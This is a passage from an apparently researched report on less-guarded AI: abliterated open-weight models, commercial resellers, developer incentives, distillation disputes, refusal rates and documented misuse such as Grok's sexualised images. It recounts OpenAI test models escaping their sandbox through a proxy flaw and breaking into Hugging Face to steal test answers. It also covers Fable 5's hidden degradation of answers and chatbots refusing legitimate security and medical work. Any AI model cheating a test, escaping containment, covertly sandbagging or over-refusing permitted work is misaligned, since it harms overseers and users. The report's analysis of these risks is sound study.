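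The 2026 figures in the table come from tags on Hugging Face. NPR reported 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. This tenfold rise is good evidence that abliteration became popular, but it overstates the growth of stripped models as a whole, because abliteration partly replaced older methods. Stokel-Walker's figure covers more tags and a later date but is only slightly higher. The small difference does not mean that growth had stopped, because both figures are minimums and many models carry more than one of the tags.

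Counts of applications vary for similar reasons. Lin and colleagues found 229 on GitHub, and two reviewers confirmed that each ran on an uncensored model. 10a Labs counted 1,643, but its search was later and broader, and its count also includes software that only recommends such a model to users.

### Venice.ai and the commercial layer

Hobbyists do most of the work described so far, but companies also take part. The most commercially developed service that 10a Labs identified is Venice.ai, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees and Jesse Proudman founded in 2024. It sells access to more than 200 models and presents itself as a private, unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. In July 2026 it raised $65 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026).

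Venice offers mainstream models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, alongside others that it labels uncensored. It paid the creator of the stripped model family that applications use most to make a new model from one of Mistral's. Venice says this model refuses 2.2% of requests. Volunteers have since published 73 repackaged versions of it, and 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either the model or Venice's paid service. Venice also sells access to a model that someone stripped with the automated tool from November 2025. Venice's basic uncensored text model costs $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a customer can send hundreds of thousands of words for less than a dollar.

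The $1 billion valuation does not measure demand for stripped models, since some customers may come for privacy or for the convenience of having many mainstream models in one place. Neither 10a Labs nor SiliconANGLE reports how use is split among these purposes.

A company that hosts a model can in principle monitor its users, but privacy technology can prevent this. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes systems in which a prompt is encrypted on its way to a protected machine, and only the code on that machine can read it. A reseller such as Venice may just pass the encrypted prompt along, in which case any filtering would have to happen on the protected machine.

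Smaller companies sell similar access. Lin and colleagues examined websites that advertised uncensored AI and confirmed that 52 of them ran on at least one uncensored open-weight model. The most common service was erotic role-play, which 37 sites offered. Most of the 52 also offered ordinary models, and about 70% charged for credits or subscriptions. Nearly half used a model whose licence did not permit commercial use.

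The large marketplaces carried almost none of these models, at least in 2025. OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many companies, and Miller reports that it was processing roughly 25 trillion tokens a day by November 2026. When Sokhansanj checked its list in October 2025, one of the 529 models was uncensored. Sokhansanj concluded that cloud hosting of uncensored models is rare. That fits OpenRouter's list, but the list would not include specialist sites like those Lin and colleagues studied.

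### What downloads can and cannot show

Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads by September 2025, not counting 837 models with no download data. Hugging Face publishes no counts per user, and downloads can overstate the number of users because someone who moves to a new computer or starts a fresh cloud server may download the same model again. Downloads can also understate it, because one copy behind a website or a Telegram bot can serve thousands of people, and Hugging Face's figures do not include copies fetched from other registries.

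A download doesn't prove that anyone ran the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a popular program whose automatic tests keep downloading a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses. Downloads also don't show what a model is for, since a novelist and a fraudster who download the same file look identical in the data.

It is unclear whether most people choose the compressed copies. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models made up nearly half of the repositories but only about 10% of downloads, which seems to contradict the importance that 10a Labs gives to redistributors. The 10% figure is doubtful, though, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels, which are often missing, and because the largest redistributor in the 10a Labs study accounts for 21.5% of all downloads in Sokhansanj's data.

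Downloads are more useful for judging scale. The modified models had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted 2.2 billion downloads across Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, so the modified models account for about 2%. The true share may be lower, because the 2.2 billion excludes a user's repeat downloads of a model on the same day, while Sokhansanj's 43.1 million probably includes them.

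Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million downloads in all, four times Sokhansanj's total. Their broader definition explains much of the difference. Nearly half of the downloads came from ten models, including the early Mistral model, GPT-J and others that nobody had stripped. Only about 8% of the models on their list had more than 10,000 downloads.

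Mainstream chatbots reach far more people than stripped models do. Google's Gemini app alone passed one billion monthly users in August 2026, according to The Information. Even if each of the 43.1 million downloads of stripped models had gone to a different person, that would be about 4% of Gemini's users. The download total is a year older, and producers have greatly increased their output since then. It also leaves out people who use stripped models through a website or a bot, and there is no public count of these users.

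## Why do developers publish capable models whose safeguards can be removed?

People who remove a model's safeguards start from weights that a developer chose to publish. Developers know that some copies will lose their safeguards, but they publish the weights because doing so attracts customers and helps sell other products, while any misuse mostly harms other people.

### What a developer gains

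Releasing a model's weights for free can get foreigners to try it even if few of them know or trust the company that made it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.ai, said in late 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models. A business unwilling to send its data to a Chinese company can still run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

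Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, wants wide use too, but it also wants a share of the revenue. Under Kimi K3's licence, companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Within 48 hours of K3's launch in July 2026, Moonshot had so many requests that it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Moonshot had promised the weights but not yet released them, so the rush shows demand for the model more than for downloads.

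Outsiders also improve a published model at their own expense. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models under a permissive licence, and Lambert lists several of them among the open-weight models that researchers use. Alibaba can adopt whatever these researchers publish, and hobbyists modify Qwen to run on laptops without being asked. Alibaba can also earn money when customers run Qwen on the cloud computers it rents out.

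Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for coding and office work, in December 2026. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) points out that Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it. It charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and it runs Ergo on chips it designed. Amazon (2026) gives a different reason, that customers want the control open weights provide. Both reasons can be true, since customers who want the option of running Ergo elsewhere may still find Amazon's cloud the most convenient.

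Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, so it gains from almost any popular model. It publishes its own Nemotron models along with much of their training data. Meta follows a related strategy, which Lambert calls commoditising a complement. A company using this strategy lowers the price of whatever its customers need alongside its main product. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses little if AI models become cheap. But Muse Spark Open, its recent open-weight model, has the same $20 million threshold as Kimi K3, which suggests that Meta does not want other companies to profit freely from reselling the model.

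Companies also use open weights to compete with closed rivals that have better models. DeepSeek lets anyone host its models and charges very little for its own service. Mistral, a French company, probably appeals to European customers who would rather not depend on the United States or China. Ability alone is unlikely to attract them, since Mistral's Large 4 scored 57.8 on an independent test of automated office work, compared with 70.0 for Ergo and 73.3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

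OpenAI has more to lose from free models because it sells access to closed ones. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases includes only one OpenAI model, gpt-oss, from August 2025. According to 李, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, complained after K3's launch that open-weight models reduce the commercial returns on frontier models.

Governments gain influence when foreigners adopt their country's models. China promotes AI as a global public good, and its companies' free models support that message. When US officials threatened Chinese developers with sanctions in July 2026, China's commerce ministry replied that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Amazon's technology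 chief, Matt Wood, made the case for American models instead, telling Fried that the market lacked a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organisation.

### What low prices do to adoption

AISI compared the cost of open and closed models while testing their hacking ability. Its long test simulates an attack on a company's network, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI also compared costs on shorter tests, counting only the tasks that both models solved every time.

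| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Long run, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Long run, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Short task, average cost | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task, average cost | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The $1.19 figure overstates DeepSeek's price advantage, because V4-Pro completed less of the simulated attack than either Opus model. The short tasks are a fairer comparison because V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 finished the same work, and V4-Pro was still about 45 times cheaper. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other companies, so actual bills may differ.

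At 28 cents a task, a business can hand over work that would not be worth paying $12.50 for, or try the same job several times and keep the best result. An attacker can do the same, and failed attempts cost little. One long run on Opus costs as much as about 71 on V4-Pro.

Low prices also attract people who have no interest in avoiding safeguards. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes Chinese open models as attractive to companies that find American ones too expensive. A company that picks the cheapest capable model also gets that model's refusal behavior, however weak. If the company builds a product on it without adding filters, its customers use a less-guarded system without choosing to.

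Open weights help keep prices down because several inference providers can sell the same model, and none has to recover the cost of training it. But they don't guarantee a low price. Moonshot charged high prices for K3, and reporters asked it whether it could sustain them. Running a model privately can also cost extra. Gupta says in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that businesses doing this with Ergo accept the expense to keep their data in house.

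### The weak incentive to invest in safeguards

Safeguards take money and staff time to build, and users mainly notice them when they get in the way. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. It instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Z.ai gained a prominent user partly because its model refused less.

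A developer that spends heavily on training a model to refuse harmful requests knows that anyone with the weights can undo that training. If someone misuses a downloaded copy, the victims are usually strangers to the developer, which may never learn of the misuse.

GLM-5.2 fits this account. In CAISI's tests, it was fairly good at resisting hidden instructions, which harm Z.ai's own customers, but it did not refuse neutrally worded requests for exploits, which harm other people. This is only one model, though, and resisting hidden instructions may be easier to train than refusing requests for exploits.

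Google has loosened its licence terms. The licences for the first three generations of Gemma, its open-weight family, restricted how people could use the models and allowed Google to limit use remotely. Gemma 4 has a standard permissive licence without those conditions. Other developers still set rules on use. *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026) reports that Ergo's licence requires users to follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these custom terms, and developers cannot enforce them against users they don't know about.

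Some developers have invested in safeguards despite the weak incentive, as the good test results of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Abu Dhabi's Falcon3 models suggest. OpenAI also sells closed products to large companies, and a scandal over its free model could damage that business, so it has more to lose than a developer that sells no such products.

These cases also weaken the claim that strict refusals drive users away. People have downloaded gpt-oss-120b in large numbers despite its refusals, though OpenAI's reputation probably accounts for some of that. Safeguards are also worth adding even if some users remove them, because they still work for everyone who runs the model as published.

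### How much does distillation explain?

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result. Distillation lets a developer that is behind skip some of the expensive work of finding out what good answers look like.

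The technique is common and often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI offers its customers tools for it. The dispute is about developers who extract answers from a competitor's model on a large scale without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Anthropic concluded that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

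In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies and said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million cost for training its V3 model leaves out the cost of the data it had extracted, though SecureWorld notes that they gave no estimate of their own. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

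Lambert, who builds open models, doubts that distillation explains so much. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert accepts that it helps early in training, especially when a model moves into a new field. But a long process follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. As developers put more effort into this later training, the answers copied from another model contribute less to the final result. The strongest model is also often not the best one to copy from.

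Lambert estimates that an early training set usually contains around a million prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a small part of one, while MiniMax's 13 million would be enough for several. Distillation may therefore have helped some companies much more than others. Anthropic's count can't confirm this, because it measures how much the companies took, not how much their models improved.

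Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. In July 2026 US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's reply that Fable 5 became public only about 15 days before K3's launch. Two weeks is too short to train a frontier model, though it might be enough for late adjustments. The reply also doesn't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot had already been copying. In September the three agencies repeated the charge that Moonshot had used data from Fable 5 to train K3.

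OpenAI has its own evidence, but little of it bears on K3. The company traced a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and attributed the core of it to people linked to Moonshot. According to *OpenAI dispara contra los creadores de Kimi por supuestamente copiar su IA* (Erard, 2026), the campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July. K3 had been out for more than a week by then, so most of that material could only have helped later models.

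Dean Ball, whose view deserves particular weight, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance, even though OpenAI would benefit if people believed that it did. Most likely, distillation saved some Chinese developers time and money, but they also had to do a lot of difficult work themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the compatible point that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a developer catch up and gives it little chance of overtaking.

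American companies also use Chinese models to train their own. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot had published the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' answers this way. Sequoia, which invests in AI companies, would like American developers to offer a legal way to do the same with their models.

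Distillation could also produce models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, gives a similar warning. This is a reasonable concern, because someone who collects Claude's answers to coding problems gets few examples of refusals and none of Anthropic's filters or monitoring. But the distilled model's developer can still train it to refuse. MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February 2026, still ranked among the safest developers in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot.

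### The public case for and against openness

Supporters of open weights argue that the public gains more than the developers do. Some of these benefits are hard to get any other way. AISI says some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to a model's weights. Hospitals and law firms can run the model on their own machines and keep confidential records there. Hugging Face valued this too, because it didn't have to send stolen credentials or attack records to another company.

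Open weights also free governments and businesses from a foreign provider's decisions about who may use its model. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China. Lambert also argues that nobody should have to trust a small group of companies to govern such a powerful technology.

Publishing a model spreads that power less widely than the argument suggests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits per number it needs about 1,400 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Universities and companies with servers can run it, but most individuals must rely on an inference provider. Everyone also depends on a few developers for the next model. Uren reports that the Chinese government is considering export limits on new open-weight models, which would leave foreign users with the copies they already have.

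The main argument against openness is that a release is permanent. AISI warns that publishing a model with strong hacking abilities creates a lasting risk of misuse. Open-weight models trail closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare, but AISI found that this gap had narrowed.

Both sides cite the Hugging Face attack. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that it showed open models making defence easier. Uren agrees that GLM-5.2 was useful, but expects open-weight models to be able to carry out such an attack soon. OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the test, and users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards too. Vetted access to a closed model could have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its records to another company.

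Most people making these arguments have money or a career at stake. Ng invests in startups, which benefit from cheap models, and accuses closed developers of stoking fear to get rules that hamper their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models and would gain if governments restricted open ones. Lambert's career is in open models, and Amazon sells the computing power to run them. AISI sells no models, which makes its mixed verdict more persuasive. It says that open weights have real benefits and that their danger grows with a model's abilities. On that view, publishing a small writing assistant is much easier to justify than publishing a model that can break into a company's network by itself.

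## Why do people choose less-guarded chatbots?

Researchers can't observe what people do with a model on their own computer, so the evidence about their motives is mostly indirect. Some of it comes from the applications that developers build on models stripped of their safety controls. General-purpose chatbots, the largest group in the 10a Labs count (37%), are weak evidence of any particular motive, because people might want one for privacy, fiction or crime. The security and document tools (16% each) suggest a practical motive, because a refusal partway through a security test or a batch of files can ruin the whole job. These percentages are only a rough guide to demand, because a project with one user counts as much as one with thousands.

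### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of someone turning to a less-guarded model is Hugging Face's, in July 2026. It began while OpenAI was measuring how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could hack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that each supply a known software flaw and require working attack code. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters to see the most they could do.

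The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software packages through a proxy. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in this proxy and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on its servers, stole credentials and reached the database that held the solutions. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, dating from 9 to 13 July. Its summary, in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. The only customer content the models opened was five datasets that seem to relate to such tests.

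Hugging Face caught an intrusion with its AI-assisted monitoring, then had to work out what the intruder had done. The security team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models refused "a large part of that work", as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

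Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, which helped it decode most of the intruder's encrypted commands, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The team finished in hours what Hugging Face says would usually take days.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know who had attacked it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to get some stolen credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face vetted access to its models for security work.

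The case is strong evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender during an attack. It is weaker evidence against having safeguards, because the attacking models were running without them. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Hugging Face itself says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

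Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders in the middle of an attack need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code and a provider that won't flag their account (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but his complaint fairly describes what had just happened.

Andrew Ng describes a less urgent version of the same problem in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team wanted to check OpenWorker, its open-source AI agent, for security flaws. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible attacks and then refused to continue. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to hand the work to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng was promoting OpenWorker at the time, but the request was plainly legitimate because the team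 was checking its own code.

Both teams used open-weight models as the developers had released them. The teams' experience helps explain the demand for models that refuse less, but neither team needed a model that had been modified to remove its refusals.

### How often strict chatbots refuse legitimate work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. The rate was much higher for some of the most important work, at 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack. The models refused none of the requests to analyse logs. Hugging Face did have trouble with that task, probably because its logs were full of working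 attack code.

Campbell and colleagues found that students who said they were authorised to do the work were refused more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed the claim of authority from the same requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, by contrast, models complied far more often when a user claimed to be a researcher. The studies covered different subjects, and Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, which may explain the difference. False claims can therefore sometimes get a user help, but people with a legitimate purpose can't rely on explaining it.

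Newer models differ widely in how often they refuse requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in sets of three. Each set used the same task with three different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates ran from less than 1% to about 95%. The strictest model was Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot, a company known for releasing open-weight models. A third of the requests involved harmless proteins, so Kimi must have refused at least four-fifths of those to reach 95% overall.

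The study also shows that a model can become stricter without becoming safer. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the requests apart. Its refusal rate was 79 percentage points higher for the most sensitive group than for the harmless group. For Claude Opus 4.7, this gap was 65% smaller than for earlier versions because the model refused more harmless requests and was no better at catching the sensitive ones.

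A broad safety filter can block many medical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) reported that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It also refused 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases, in which the model had to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost no questions in either set. Fable 5 correctly answered 96.6% of the exam questions it did not refuse, so difficulty was not the reason for its refusals.

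These figures are probably much lower since Anthropic rewrote its biology filter in August. The study may also overstate the effect on ordinary users. The researchers used Fable 5 through its programming interface and got no answer when it refused a question, but in the Claude app a less capable model usually takes over.

Anthropic's later models refuse less, though still often. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate environments such as games and software. Providers refused requests to only four of the 20 models tested, all of them Claude models. Fable 5 refused 80% of the items, and its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 41%. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 coding items but only 11 of 334 involving games, so a programmer would encounter far more refusals than a game designer.

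These tests all cover areas where developers expect trouble, mainly biology and computing. Their results explain why biologists and security staff complain so much. The tests did not measure the refusal rate for everyday questions, which is almost certainly far lower.

### Why a filter blocks so many legitimate users

An attacker and a defender can send the same words, so any filter will make some mistakes. A stricter filter misses fewer attackers but blocks more legitimate users.

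Anthropic chose strict safeguards for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only those. This margin of blocked harmless requests was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more routine coding. The company admits elsewhere that many users find the safeguards "overly broad". Anthropic says the alternative to a broad biology filter was to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

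A filter can be accurate and still block mostly innocent people. Suppose 100,000 people each ask one security question, and one in 1,000 is an attacker. That makes 100 attackers and 99,900 legitimate users. Citing Anthropic, a security practitioner said in SecurityBrief UK that Fable 5 blocks roughly 5% of legitimate requests, but reported seeing considerably more blocked in testing. The strict filter below uses the 5% figure, and the other rates are invented.

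| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers blocked | 95% | 80% |
| Share of legitimate users blocked | 5% | 1% |
| Attackers blocked | 95 | 80 |
| Attackers missed | 5 | 20 |
| Legitimate users blocked | 4,995 | 999 |
| Legitimate users blocked for each attacker blocked | About 53 | About 12 |

The strict filter correctly classifies about 95% of attackers and about 95% of legitimate users, but it blocks 53 legitimate users for every attacker it stops because attackers are so rare. If only one person in 10,000 were an attacker, the same filter would block more than 500 legitimate users for every attacker it stopped.

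Replacing the looser filter with the strict one stops 15 more attackers but also blocks 3,996 more legitimate users, or about 266 for each extra attacker. That may be justified if the attacker could start an epidemic and the legitimate users only get a weaker model, but it isn't if the attacker wants a phishing email.

A better filter can block more harmful requests and fewer legitimate ones, but it cannot distinguish between them when they look identical. In those cases, the provider has to find out who is asking, which is the purpose of vetted access.

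Models sometimes refuse even requests meant to prevent harm. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to examine 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 57 and 37, respectively. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examined all 200. Someone choosing a model for this work would have a good reason to pick the one that refuses less.

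### Privacy and the fear of losing access

Privacy is a better explanation for why people avoid hosted chatbots than for why they want models with the refusals removed. Someone who only wants to keep documents at home can run an ordinary open-weight model. But the two motives can overlap. A person with an embarrassing but legal question may worry that a provider will read it, refuse to answer and flag the account, and running a model without refusals at home removes all three worries.

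Users of hosted models can also lose access because of decisions they can't predict, while a downloaded model would keep working. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users for more than two weeks because of a US export order.

A provider can also make a model less useful without withdrawing it. When Fable 5 came out, readers of its 319-page safety document noticed that the model would quietly give worse answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from researchers and developers within hours. Anthropic apologised about two days later and called the hidden limits "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Sabotage AI Researchers Using Claude*). The company had hidden them because attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be broader and blocks more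 legitimate work.

Users therefore got honesty, but also more refusals. The episode probably encouraged more distrust than an ordinary refusal would, because a user who is refused at least knows to try another model.

### Sex, fiction and companionship

Developers build relatively few projects openly devoted to sexual content. 10a Labs found 76 for erotic role-play and 16 for erotic stories, together about 6% of the applications. They averaged only 3.7 stars on GitHub, which suggests they are small personal projects.

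By contrast, erotic role-play was the most common service on the uncensored-AI websites that Lin and colleagues examined. Venice charges $0.50 per million input tokens for its role-play model, two and a half times the price of its basic uncensored one. Sellers presumably offer what people will pay for, so the websites are probably a better guide to public demand than GitHub, where people who would pay for a role-play site are unlikely to publish code. Some people also use general-purpose models for sexual content. WYSU found several X users who said they had made pornography with such models after the safety controls were removed.

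These sources do not separate people who want erotica from people who want company. Someone who talks to the same character every evening may want both, and a chatbot that refuses to continue would disappoint them either way. People who want violent fiction are even harder to identify in the counts, because a thriller writer does not need a specialized app.

### People who intend harm

Some users say they want help with violence or crime. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended software that removes refusals. The chat-room claim is weak evidence of a real plan, but both cases show people looking for a less-guarded model to help them do harm.

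10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, but that share does not measure how many users are criminals. The category covers hacking, fraud and malicious software, but also content that exploits the lack of safeguards, and paid security testers may use the same hacking tools as thieves. Only nine of the applications were dedicated generators of malicious software. The company classed the remaining three-quarters, 1,232 applications, as ambiguous, so it did not count plainly legitimate uses separately. Criminals also have good reason to keep their tools off a public site, so the count may miss some of these tools.

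### Are models neutral tools?

Some people object to refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who writes software that removes them, told WYSU that a model is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. On this view, criminals use models as they use other tools, and the toolmaker is not to blame. Weidmann also objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate".

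Weidmann also argues that if only governments and large companies have unrestricted models, the people who are already powerful will stay powerful. Weidmann is therefore working to keep the software available even if hosting sites start deleting stripped models.

The argument about power is right that access to AI is unequal. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Removing refusals from other models does little to reduce this inequality, because the public still lacks Mythos 5 and the computers needed to run the largest open-weight models. Less-guarded models can also hurt people who have little power, such as the targets of scam calls.

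The comparison with a search engine is weaker because a search engine finds what someone has already written, while a chatbot can adapt an answer to a person's situation and help them correct their next attempt. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, many chatbot answers helped more than web searches did.

Ng makes a milder version of the argument in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. Ng writes that there is only so much anyone can do to make a hammer safe, so people should worry more about responsible use. But Ng accepts that models should refuse to give detailed directions for hurting people or to help with clearly criminal acts, and software like Weidmann's removes those refusals too.

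Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, told WYSU that encouragement from chatbots is more worrying than instructions. Some models stripped of safety controls cheerfully praise the user for a plan to build a bomb. Hunter fears that someone with no other social contact might go further because the chatbot keeps approving.

Hunter bases this reply on observations of models, not on measurements of how people react. Mainstream chatbots can also be too agreeable, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025. But Hunter has found a real difference between a chatbot and a simple tool, because a hammer gives no encouragement. The danger is also greater with a stripped model at home, because it will not refuse when the conversation turns to a bomb, and no provider's staff can read the exchange and call the police.

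## What misuse has been traced to less-guarded systems?

The best-documented misuse involved Grok, the hosted chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In the winter of 2025–26, people used it in public view to make millions of sexualised images of real people. The evidence on hacking, terrorism and biological weapons is more limited, and much of it concerns mainstream assistants or does not identify the model.

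A criminal case can show that someone used a model while doing harm, whereas a test shows only what the model will say. Blaming weak safeguards also requires a reason to think that stronger ones would have prevented or reduced the harm, since the offender might have managed with a stricter chatbot, a search engine or no help at all.

### Sexualised images from Grok

xAI, the company that built Grok, advertised its permissiveness from the outset. It promised a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). By May 2025 some users were already getting Grok to undress women in photographs. In December xAI gave every X user tools for generating and editing images. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a one-line request, and Grok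 would post the altered picture for everyone to see.

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. That is more than 8,000 an hour. Bloomberg reported a separate 24-hour count in early January of about 6,700 an hour, which was 84 times the output of the five largest deepfake websites combined. The two counts define the images differently, but they are close enough to make the scale believable.

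The number of images of children is less certain. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says that users made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center extrapolated this figure from a sample, counting sexualised images of people who appeared to be children. Some of those images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material, and apparent age is hard to judge, but even with a large error the total would still be in the thousands. Grok's separate website and app produced more graphic material than X did. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined 800 items recovered from them and judged that almost 10% were sexual images of people who looked very young. By March 2026 Irish police had 244 open investigations into images made with Grok, about half of them concerning child abuse material.

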